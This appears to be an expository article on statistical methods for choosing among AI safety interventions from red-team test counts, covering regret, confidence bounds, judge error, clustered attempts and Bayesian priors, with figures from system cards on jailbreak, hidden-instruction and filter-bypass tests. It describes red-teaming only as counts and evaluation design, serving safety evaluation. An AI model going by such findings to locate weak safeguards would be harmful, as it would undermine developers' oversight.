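# Choosing among AI safety interventions under a fixed evaluation budget

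## The decision: options, tests, losses and regret

AI developers often have several candidate changes, or interventions, that might make a system safer. They may retrain a model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably, add a filter that blocks harmful outputs, or do both. Before choosing, a developer runs red-team tests, in which people or programs deliberately attack the system and count how often it produces something harmful. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls this adversarial probing a central method for evaluating generative AI. Because the tests are expensive, the developer must deploy something after testing some options many times and others rarely or never.

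Turning that record into a choice is a problem in statistical decision theory, the branch of statistics that studies how to act on limited data. A doctor who chooses a treatment from trial results faces much the same problem, and economists have worked out much of the theory for that case.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) names three things that safety tests inform: whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should target. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each new stage of use. Keeping the current system is also an option, and a developer who waits for more data is usually choosing it, because that system goes on running in the meantime. A developer with three training variants and three filters has sixteen configurations to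 consider (counting "no change" as a fourth choice of each kind), and some of them will reach the decision untested.

### What an attempt costs

A red-team attempt is one try at getting a harmful output from the system. It needs an attacker, the system and a judge to decide whether the output is harmful. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another AI model. *N-GLARE* (2025), which proposes a safety test that uses fewer resources, explains that the running times add up even when models fill all three roles.

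Fully automated evaluations can be cheap. *VERA-MH* (2026), which tests how chatbots treat users who may be suicidal, uses models to play the users and grade the conversations, at around $220 per chatbot provider. Human work can cost more than model calls. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), also on mental-health dialogue, reports about 125,000 model calls, but the largest cost was 218 hours of human calibration, training and annotation. The choice of judge also affects the cost. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), grading one paper in PaperBench, a benchmark in which AI agents reproduce research papers, costs $66 with a small model as judge and about $830 with a stronger one. The same article puts a sweep of 21,730 agent runs at about $40,000, or roughly $320,000 with eight repeats of each. Those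 runs mostly measure ability rather than safety, but red-teaming an agent involves similarly long runs.

The evaluation budget is the maximum number, or total cost, of attempts the developer can make across all options. Among the 228 red-teaming exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks, and some set a fixed number of queries.

Even a large budget can produce little evidence. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paid red-teamers to attack four versions of Anthropic's output filters and try to extract detailed answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got usable answers to more than five of eight target questions.

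| Filter system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier (reads the output together with the prompt) | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage (a cheap screen, then a stronger filter) | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
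| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The system in the last row was attacked for an estimated 1,736 hours. Its rate is the lowest of the four, but it is based on a single discovery. A second would have raised the rate to about 0.010 and put the system behind the two above it. The rows are also not a clean comparison because the target questions, the bounty scheme and the model behind the filter changed between rounds.

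### The harm rate

The harm rate of an option is the probability that one red-team attempt draws a harmful output from the system with that intervention in place. The developer cannot observe this rate directly, but can estimate it as k/n after seeing k harmful outputs in n attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical example to explain the difference between the estimate and the underlying rate. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one, nobody disputes the two numbers, but the claim that the new treatment is better concerns patients outside the trial.

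A harm rate also depends on the test as much as on the system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a new attack procedure or scoring rule changes the rate even when the model stays the same. The wording of the testers' instructions can change it too. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 simulated attacks, varying the instructions while keeping the attacking model and method fixed. Success rates were higher when the instructions gave examples of the harm and lower when they defined it. A developer comparing options therefore has to test them all with the same attackers, instructions and judge.

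The sample size also depends on what counts as one attempt. Kaur counts a hundred probes by an expert as one trial if each probe is shaped by the reply to the one before. This is part of why a developer may have a sample of only twenty.

An invented developer has four options. The current system, S, has been in use long enough that its harm rate is well measured, at 4%. Training variant A gave 4 harmful outputs in 200 attempts, and output filter B gave none in 20. Option C, which combines A and B, has not been tested. A 4% harm rate is plausible. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that, on 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks, the leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) gave a violating answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two under 1%.

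### Loss, decision rules and regret

A loss is a number for how bad it is to deploy an option, given its true harm rate. The simplest choice makes loss proportional to the harm rate, so that twice the harm counts as twice as bad. Real losses include more than harm. Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, and a developer would want to include the drawbacks in the last two columns of the filter table.

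A decision rule assigns an option to deploy, or a probability of deploying each option, to every possible set of test results. It has to cover results that did not occur, because its quality depends on how it performs across all the samples the developer might have drawn. The most obvious rule is to deploy the option with the lowest observed rate of harmful responses, k/n. Economists call this the empirical success rule because they count good outcomes, which here are harmless responses.

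Regret measures how far a choice falls short of the best one available. If L(d) is the loss from deploying option d, then

R(d) = L(d) − min { L(j) : j any option }

Suppose S and A are the only options and loss is the harm rate. If A's true rate is 2%, deploying A causes no regret, while keeping S causes a regret of 2 percentage points, or twenty extra harmful outputs per thousand attempts. If A's true rate is 5%, keeping S is right and deploying A causes a regret of 1 point.

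Test results vary by chance, so a rule will sometimes pick the worse option. Manski (2019) shows in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions* that, with two options, a rule's expected regret is the probability that it picks the worse one times the gap between the two. The table below gives the expected regret of two rules, each applied to 200 independent attempts on A.

| Rule | Expected regret if A's true rate is 2% | Expected regret if A's true rate is 5% |
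|---|---|---|
| Deploy A if its observed rate is below 4% (7 harmful outputs or fewer) | 4.9% × 2 points = 0.10 | 21% × 1 point = 0.21 |
| Deploy A only if a one-sided 5% significance test shows it to be better (3 or fewer) | 57% × 2 points = 1.14 | 0.9% × 1 point = 0.01 |

The significance test almost never leads the developer to adopt a worse system, but when A would halve the harm, the developer still keeps S more often than not. Whether that is a fault depends on the developer's reasons for trusting S. Manski objects that the theory of testing gives no reason to treat the two errors so differently. That seems right where the harm rate is all that matters. A developer with years of experience of S outside the test might still want the burden of proof on A, but should then write that preference into the loss, where its size can be debated, instead of leaving it to a conventional 5% significance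 level.

### Where the theory comes from

The statistician Abraham Wald developed this framework in work from 1939 and 1950. The decision maker lists every possible state of the world (here, every possible combination of harm rates) and judges each rule by its average result over repeated samples in each state. Usually no rule is best in all states. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, quote Thomas Ferguson's remark in his 1967 textbook that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting". Choosing a rule therefore requires a further criterion, and Wald studied two. The Bayesian approach averages results over the states using a prior distribution, and the worst-case approach picks the rule whose worst case is least bad. Leonard Savage thought the worst-case approach "ultrapessimistic" because it can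 lead a person to ignore any amount of data. In 1951 he proposed minimax regret, which minimizes the largest expected regret.

Manski (2004), in *Statistical treatment rules for heterogeneous populations*, applied these ideas to a planner who must assign treatments to people based on a randomized trial, and he used minimax regret to choose the rule. He also noted that the same concepts can guide sample design. An AI developer is in a similar position, with interventions in place of treatments and attempts in place of patients.

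### Estimating, certifying and choosing

Developers use the same test counts for three jobs, each with its own standard of success. An estimate of a harm rate succeeds if it is close to the true rate. Certification succeeds if it shows that a system's harm rate is below some limit. A choice succeeds if the deployed option is the best one or nearly as good. The best option can still fail certification if every option is bad, and two certified systems may have quite different harm rates.

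The required sample sizes also differ. Kaur calculates that at a harm rate of 1%, 299 attempts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no harm under 5%. Detecting that one system has half the harm rate of another, with the usual 80% chance of success, takes about 3,679 attempts on each. Kaur concludes that comparison is the harder task, which is true if comparing means proving a difference, but a developer can choose between systems without proving one. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, observes that making the best choice between two treatments requires only ranking them correctly. And when two options are so close that they are hard to rank, choosing the worse one makes little difference.

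He gives an example from melanoma surgery. The investigators enrolled 1,939 patients, based on a conventional calculation of how many they needed to detect a difference. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov worked out that 488 would have been enough to limit the expected loss from choosing wrongly to the level the investigators had accepted in their own assumptions.

Confusing a test with a decision can also lead people to dismiss an option that might help. In an early COVID-19 trial, 19 of 99 patients on the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir died within 28 days, against 25 of 100 on standard care. The difference was not statistically significant, and the investigators reported observing no benefit. Manski thinks a clinician could reasonably have read the same numbers as suggestive evidence for the drugs, at a time when standard care was changing quickly and nobody knew it to be good. The investigators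 had asked whether the trial proved a benefit, and treatment guidelines then cited the lack of statistical significance as a negative finding.

### Which option the counts favour

Under the lowest-observed-rate rule, the developer choosing among S, A, B and C picks B, which had an observed harm rate of 0%, against 2% for A and 4% for S. That choice is questionable because a filter with a true harm rate of 4% would also produce no harmful output in twenty attempts about 44% of the time. A developer who starts by treating all harm rates as equally likely, then averages over those that remain plausible after the tests, estimates about 2.5% for A and 4.5% for B, and deploys A.

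There is also a case for S. A system with S's 4% rate would produce four or fewer harmful outputs in 200 attempts nearly one time in ten, so A's result does not pass the 5% test. A developer who requires that much evidence before giving up a known system will keep S. The lowest-observed-rate rule cannot rank C, which has no observed rate, but C's true rate may well be the lowest of the four if the filter catches what the retrained model lets through.

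## What a finite red-team sample shows

Training variant A gave 4 harmful outputs in 200 attempts, and output filter B gave none in 20. To work out how much such counts reveal about the harm rates behind them, statisticians start from a simple model. Every attempt on an option has the same probability p of drawing a harmful output, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the others. The number of harmful outputs then follows the binomial distribution:

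P(k harmful outputs in n attempts) = n! / [k! (n − k)!] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The last two factors give the probability of one particular sequence of harmful and harmless outputs, and the fraction is the number of sequences that contain k harmful outputs. If no output is harmful, k = 0 and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n.

### The highest harm rate a result allows

The model also works in reverse. Holding the result fixed, the developer raises p until a result that good would turn up only 5% of the time. That value of p is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. With no harmful outputs, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

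upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For B's 20 attempts the bound is 13.9%. A's bound is about 4.5%, which takes a computer to calculate because it involves every failure count from zero to four. B's bound is therefore about three times as high as A's, even though B had no failures and A had four. When there are no failures, the "rule of three" approximates the bound as 3/n, where n is the number of attempts, which gives 15% for B.

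The 95% means that if the developer repeated the whole exercise many times, at least 95% of the bounds would lie at or above the true rate. It does not mean that B's harm rate has a 95% chance of being below 13.9%, which would require a prior. The bound is also not a good way to rank options, because a developer who always deployed the option with the lowest bound would almost never deploy one with few tests.

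Many published evaluations use a simpler error bar, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, here √[p(1 − p)/n] with k/n in place of p. This error bar works badly when harm is rare. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards), Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% ± 0.66% of 300 harmful election-related requests, a range that extends above 100%. Four earlier models scored 100% and are reported without error bars. The exact upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.6% for one failure in 300 and 1.0% for none, so Mythos 5.1 is hard to tell apart from the earlier models on this test.

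### What a clean result can certify

Kaur calculates how far a clean result should move someone's beliefs. The calculation compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate p_u and an acceptable rate p_s, which Kaur usually sets at half of p_u. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable one:

Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

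Multiplying the prior odds that the system has the elevated rate by Λ gives the odds after a clean test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test set, and an elevated rate of 0.1% compared with 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so a clean result lowers the odds by only about 23%.

For A and B, suppose the two hypotheses are failure rates of p_u = 4% and p_s = 2%. B's twenty clean attempts give a likelihood ratio of 0.66. With k harmful outputs in n attempts, the ratio is (p_u/p_s)^k × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n − k), which is 0.28 for A. A's result is stronger evidence for the lower rate, even with four failures, because a system with a 4% rate would fail about eight times on average.

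Solving for n gives the number of clean attempts that pushes the ratio down to a chosen level τ. With r = p_s/p_u,

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / [p_u(1 − r)]

How small τ should be depends on how much worse an unsafe release is than a needless delay. Kaur's sample sizes for r = 0.5 are:

| What a clean result should achieve | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
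| Halve the odds of the elevated rate (τ = 0.5) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep the chance that a system at this rate passes below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is enough for every row at a harm rate of 1%, but only for the first row at 0.1%. The same formula gives the lowest harm rate that a test of feasible size, N_max, can say anything useful about:

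p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N_max(1 − r)]

With 100,000 independent attempts and τ = 0.5, the limit is about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur argues that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The limit holds for a fixed scoring rule. A stricter judge that also flags borderline outputs will count more events, which can raise a harm category's measured rate above the limit, but the test then measures a broader class of outputs.

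Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. With 520 prompts, the two carry equal weight when the elevated rate is about 0.13%, and at 1% the clean result carries 1.4 times as much. Kaur offers this as a reason not to dismiss benchmarks. The comparison is a little misleading, because a system with a 1% rate would fail about five times in 520, so even a single failure, like a clean result, favours the lower rate. A single failure is evidence of danger only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%. However, a reproduced failure does establish that the system can produce the harmful output, which no clean result can rule out.

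For detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, Kaur's figure of about 3,679 attempts per option matches the standard formula

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% test and 0.842 to the 80% chance of success. A two-sided test needs 4,670. In Kaur's simulations AdvBench would detect such a fall 22.6% of the time, and HarmBench, with 400 prompts, 18.7% of the time. These figures depend on the assumed starting rate. At 8%, half of the eight suites are large enough.

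### Attempts that resemble one another

Everything so far assumes independent attempts, which red-team attempts rarely are. Testers write many prompts from a few templates, or run the same prompt several times. If a system fails on one version it will probably fail on others, so each extra version adds less information than a new prompt would. The usual correction is the design effect,

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

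where m is the number of attempts in a cluster and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (no more alike than any other attempts) to 1 (always identical). Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models reveal dangerous biomedical information, each family of 120 prompts consists of 24 scenarios in five wordings. The effective sample size is 120 if ρ is 0, 40 if it is 0.5, and 24 if it is 1.

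Clustering can change the conclusion drawn from a red-team sample. Anthropic sent each of 61 malicious coding requests to its models ten times. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the runs and Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6%. If all 610 runs per model were independent, the gap would be about 3.5 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real difference. If ρ, the correlation between runs of the same request, were 0.5, the design effect would be 5.5 and the same gap would be only 1.5 standard errors. Anthropic does not publish ρ, so a reader cannot tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

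The effective sample size is only an approximation, and Kaur warns against putting it into the exact bound. Suppose B's 20 attempts were four templates in five wordings each, with ρ = 0.1. The effective sample size is about 14, which would give an upper bound of 18.9%. A beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between templates, gives 16.7%. The bound for independent attempts was 13.9%.

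A developer can also estimate the effect of clustering from the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a clustered standard error for this purpose. As *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets it out, the formula is

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, s_i is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, s̄ is their average, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different attempts in the same cluster. Prompts that fail together increase the total. The method is no help with a clean result like B's, because every term is then zero, so the developer has to borrow a value of ρ from options that did fail. Ignoring such problems is common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard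 errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, meaning that the true ones are roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

The failure rate also depends on whether failures are counted per prompt or per response. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic counted four failures among 328 prompts but sampled five responses to each prompt. The rate per response is closer to what users experience, but it cannot be calculated because Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

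### Adaptive campaigns

An adaptive campaign, in which each probe builds on the last reply, counts as a single trial. Kaur requires the next trial to start fresh, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Anthropic's automated attacker for cybersecurity tests can make up to 400 calls in a session and gets eight runs per model. Eight runs on a task without a success would leave an upper bound of 31% on the chance that a run succeeds. Treating 3,200 calls as independent trials would give a bound near 0.1%, but that bound would apply to a single call, and it would be wrong because calls within a run depend on each other.

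The red-teaming of Anthropic's production filter has the same problem. Red-teamers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If the queries were independent, the upper bound on the rate would be 0.024 per thousand, which is above the 0.0187 observed for the last-generation filter. But the queries came from people working on an attack over many hours, so they were not independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

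One campaign can nevertheless provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, its failure cuts the odds that a system is unsafe ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same when the harm rate in question is 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe systems, one failure cuts the odds by only a third. Developers therefore need to know how often a campaign succeeds against acceptable systems and against vulnerable ones, and measuring the second rate requires running it on a system known to be vulnerable. Kaur finds that laboratories often build vulnerable reference models but almost never report the success rate against them.

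OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to scoring whole attack campaigns rather than individual attempts. For attackers that adapt over several turns, OpenAI counts the model as successful at a budget of n attempts only if it withstands all n.

### Mistakes by the judge

The count k is the number of outputs that a judge labelled harmful, and judges make mistakes. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe a judge by its true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless outputs it flags. The rate that the developer measures is then, on average,

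measured rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automated judges with human labels on 1,040 responses from two models under an automated attack. Humans labeled 48 of the responses (4.6%) as successes, while the judges' rates for the same responses ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The table below shows the errors of four judges. Its last column uses the formula to calculate how large a true 2-point gap, between options at 4% and 2%, would appear with each judge.

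| Judge | Harmful outputs missed (of 48) | Harmless outputs flagged (of 992) | Measured rate | Apparent size of a 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% | 1.7 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% | 1.8 points |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% | 1.1 points |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% | 0.5 points |

OpenAI Moderation's overall rate is not far from the human one only because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. Of its 58 flags, 45 were wrong. Detecting the 2-point gap with it would take over thirty times as many attempts as with a perfect judge. With Llama Guard 3, it would take nearly twice as many as with a perfect judge.

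When harm is rare, false alarms distort the measured harm rate more than missed harms do, because almost every output is harmless. Llama Guard 3 flagged 2% of the harmless responses in that comparison. If it had judged variant A with the same error rates, the four flags in 200 would be expected from a perfectly safe system. The cutoff on a scoring scale also affects the measured rate. With one judge that gave scores from 1 to 5, counting 3 and above as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5 gave 1.3%.

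A developer who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula:

corrected rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from 1978, and add an interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates themselves. They state the correction for the rate of correct answers, and the version here is for the rate of harmful outputs. Suppose people have labelled 500 harmless and 50 harmful outputs to measure the error rates of a judge as good as Llama Guard 3. By their variance formula, a corrected rate of 2% from 200 attempts has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for a perfect judge. Most of the calibration error comes from estimating the false positive rate, so the labelled set should consist mainly of harmless outputs.

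Feng and colleagues use a small human-labelled set in a similar way, to certify that a failure rate is below a tolerance. Their test limits the chance of wrong certification, but it beats using human labels alone only if the judge is good enough. Their main illustration uses 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a tolerance of 25%. At a 2% harm rate, 100 labelled outputs would include about two harmful ones, too few to show how often the judge misses harm.

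Using error rates from another study is risky. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested a HarmBench classifier on 596 human-labelled outputs and found it caught 97% of the harmful ones. In the comparison above, the HarmBench classifier caught 56%. The difference may come from the outputs or from what the human labellers counted as harmful. Three general-purpose models acting as judges on the same 596 outputs caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones.

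If the judge makes errors at the same rates on every option, the measured gap between options is smaller than the true gap, but their order stays right on average. If the error rates differ, the order can change. For example, the judge might wrongly flag 3% of A's careful refusals because they discuss the dangerous topic, but never flag the fixed message that B substitutes for blocked outputs. With a true positive rate of 90% for both, A would measure 4.7% when its true rate is 2%, and B would measure 3.6% when its true rate is 4%.

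Grading choices could change how models or attacks compare. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored below Opus 5 on single harmful requests, mostly because of responses about illegal drugs. Many of these discouraged drug use but included procedural detail, and Anthropic's deliberately conservative grading flagged them. A more lenient standard might narrow the gap. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

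Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely, because evaluators often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of several outputs. With a 2% false positive rate and fifteen independent outputs per prompt, a perfectly safe system would appear to fail on 26% of prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each harmful behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

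### Testing every option on the same prompts

Some prompts are harder to resist than others. If A and B face different prompts, part of the difference between them comes from the luck of the draw, and giving them the same prompts removes much of it. Let b be the number of prompts on which only B fails and c the number on which only A fails. The prompts on which both fail, or neither does, drop out, and the estimated difference is (b − c)/n, with

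SE² = [(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n

Suppose the developer ran B on A's 200 prompts and saw 8 failures, 3 of them on prompts that also broke A. Then b is 5 and c is 1, and the difference is 2 points with a standard error of 1.2 points. If the same totals came from separate sets of prompts, the standard error would be 1.7 points, and reducing it to 1.2 would take nearly twice as many prompts for each option. Sharing prompts helps less when fewer failures overlap, and it would not help at all if A and B failed on entirely different prompts.

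Running both options on the same prompts can also reduce Kaur's figure of 3,679. If four-fifths of the prompts that break the 0.5% option also break the 1% option, the same formula with the paired variance gives about 1,725 shared prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Wang in which paired analysis was several times more powerful. Repeated-measures analysis of variance handles more than two options, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* shows that Miller's paired comparison is a special case of it. This analysis tests whether all the options are equal, so a developer who wants the best one still has to compare the options individually.

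Testing every option on the same prompts is fair only if nobody chose those prompts because they worked against one of the options. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, meant to get around a model's refusals, by telling attackers to break its earlier models. It notes that those models' lower scores are therefore expected. Anthropic saw the same problem in a benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan, whose attacks come from public competitions. Models targeted in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark, so Anthropic stopped reporting their scores. If a developer tests new variants on prompts that broke the current system, almost any variant will look like an improvement.

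### Counts in published system cards

A developer who wants to use published results needs k, n, the unit of trial and the way the prompts are grouped. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers, dated 2023 to 2025. Only one result in them had an exact numerator and denominator, and none came with the information about dependence. The two system cards from September 2026 provide more, but mainly for secondary tests. Some of the harmful counts below are published rates multiplied by the number of runs.

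| Test | Attempts | Harmful results | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hidden instructions (Fable 5.1) | 7,124 runs, from 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios | 5 | Which scenarios failed |
| Anthropic, election requests (Mythos 5.1) | 300 prompts | 1 | Little |
| Anthropic, malicious coding (Mythos 5.1) | 610 runs of 61 prompts | 59 | Results per prompt |
| Anthropic, single harmful requests (Fable 5.1) | Not stated | 5.33% ± 0.73% | k and n |
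| OpenAI, fixed jailbreak prompts (GPT-6 Astra) | Not stated | Rates with 95% intervals | k and n |
| OpenAI, hidden instructions (GPT-6 Astra) | 1,810 attacks | 8.5% within 15 attempts | k, and results per scenario |

Anthropic's cyber classifier sometimes passes a request to an older model. Anthropic describes the failure rates with and without this fallback as comparable, at 1 in 1,653 and 4 in 5,471 respectively. But the exact upper bound on the rate with the fallback is about 0.29%, four times the rate observed without it, so the fallback could be considerably less safe without the test detecting it. Failures were also concentrated in tests where the model operates a computer's graphical interface. Attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts 4.1% of the time in those tests, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

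The error bars on single harmful requests are hard to interpret. If they are ordinary 95% intervals, they imply about 3,600 responses from Fable 5.1 and 53,000 from Opus 5. Anthropic does not explain the gap, which could reflect different numbers of runs or an allowance for clustering. Some differences are large enough that this uncertainty hardly matters. With the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that Anthropic uses on its own website, Fable 5.1's rate of harmful responses fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, a change more than six times the width of the larger error bar.

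## Choosing by posterior mean and by expected loss

The estimated harm rates of 2.5% for training variant A (4 harmful outputs in 200 attempts) and 4.5% for output filter B (none in 20) are posterior means. For each option, the developer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible harm rates, and uses Bayes' theorem to update it with the test counts. The updated distribution is the posterior, and its average is the posterior mean. Under the posterior-mean rule, the developer deploys the option with the lowest posterior mean.

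### Updating a prior with test counts

Statisticians usually choose a Beta distribution as the prior for a rate because it makes the arithmetic easy. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b) and gives a harm rate p a density proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The binomial probability of k harmful outputs in n attempts is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). By Bayes' theorem the posterior density is proportional to the product of the two:

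p^(a + k − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − k − 1)

This is another Beta distribution, Beta(a + k, b + n − k). To update, the developer only has to add the harmful outputs to a and the harmless ones to b. The new mean is

posterior mean = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

The uniform prior, which treats every harm rate as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1). It gives 5/202 for A and 1/22 for B. Rearranging the formula shows how the prior and the data share the work:

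posterior mean = [(a + b)/(a + b + n)] × prior mean + [n/(a + b + n)] × k/n

The estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate. John D. Cook's *Posterior mean* (2026) describes a + b as the prior's effective sample size, so a Beta(1, 19) prior carries as much weight as twenty earlier attempts with one harmful output. Statisticians call the pull toward the prior mean shrinkage, and it is strongest where data are scarce. The textbook Bayes Rules!, in *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, gives an example of two people with the same Beta(14, 1) prior, which has a mean of 93%, for the share of films that pass a simple test of how they portray women. One sees 6 of 13 films pass and the other sees 46 of 99, about 46% in each case, but their posterior means are 71% and 53%.

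The uniform prior has a mean harm rate of 50%, which is far too high for a safety intervention. Suppose the developer instead expects a harm rate of about 5%. How confident the developer is in that expectation then determines which intervention they choose.

| Prior | Prior mean | Weight, in attempts | A's posterior mean | B's posterior mean | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 2 | 2.48% | 4.55% | A |
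| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 20 | 2.27% | 2.50% | A |
| Beta(0.5, 9.5) | 5% | 10 | 2.14% | 1.67% | B |

Under Beta(1, 19), the prior has half the weight in B's estimate and pulls the observed 0% up to 2.5%. Under Beta(0.5, 9.5), it has only a third of the weight. A's estimate hardly moves because it is based on 200 attempts. With a prior mean of 5%, the two options tie when the prior weighs as much as 16 attempts, and B is favoured only when it weighs less.

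The current system S, at a well-measured 4%, is worse than A under all three priors. A developer who expects 5% would have to give that expectation the weight of more than 400 attempts for the rule to keep S.

If every option has the same number of attempts and the same prior, the posterior mean depends only on k, so the option with the fewest harmful outputs has the lowest posterior mean. Choosing by posterior mean then gives the same result as choosing by lowest observed rate, whatever that prior is. The prior can change the order only when sample sizes differ, when the developer holds different priors for different options, or when one option's rate is already known, as with S.

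Correlated attempts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the attempts on both options came from templates with five wordings each, and results from the same template had a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is then 1.4, and dividing k and n by it gives a rough correction. Under a Beta(1, 19) prior, this raises A's estimate to 2.4% and B's to 2.9%, more than doubling the gap between them.

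Some red-team results are discoveries made over a long stretch of work, with no separate attempts to count. For these, Cook gives the posterior mean as (α + k)/(β + t), where k is the number of discoveries, t is the amount of testing, and the prior is worth α discoveries in β units of testing. This formula suits Anthropic's filters, where testing found a handful of vulnerabilities in hundreds of thousands of queries. Suppose the prior has the last generation's rate, 0.0187 per thousand queries, and the weight of 100,000 queries. The estimate then rises from 0.0051 to 0.0096 per thousand for the production version and from 0.0088 to 0.0103 for the two-stage version. The production version still has the lower estimated rate, but its lead is about a sixth of the lead in the raw rates.

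### Learning the prior from past interventions

A developer who has tested many interventions need not guess a and b. A hierarchical model treats the true harm rate of each past intervention as a draw from a common Beta(a, b) distribution, and each test count as a binomial draw from that harm rate. For given values of a and b, the probability of seeing k harmful outputs in n attempts is

n!/[k!(n − k)!] × B(a + k, b + n − k)/B(a, b)

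where B is the Beta function, the constant that makes a Beta density integrate to one. Multiplying these probabilities over all past interventions shows how well any a and b fit the record. The method called empirical Bayes takes the best-fitting pair as the prior for the next intervention. A fully Bayesian analysis puts a further prior on a and b, which carries the uncertainty about them into the final answer.

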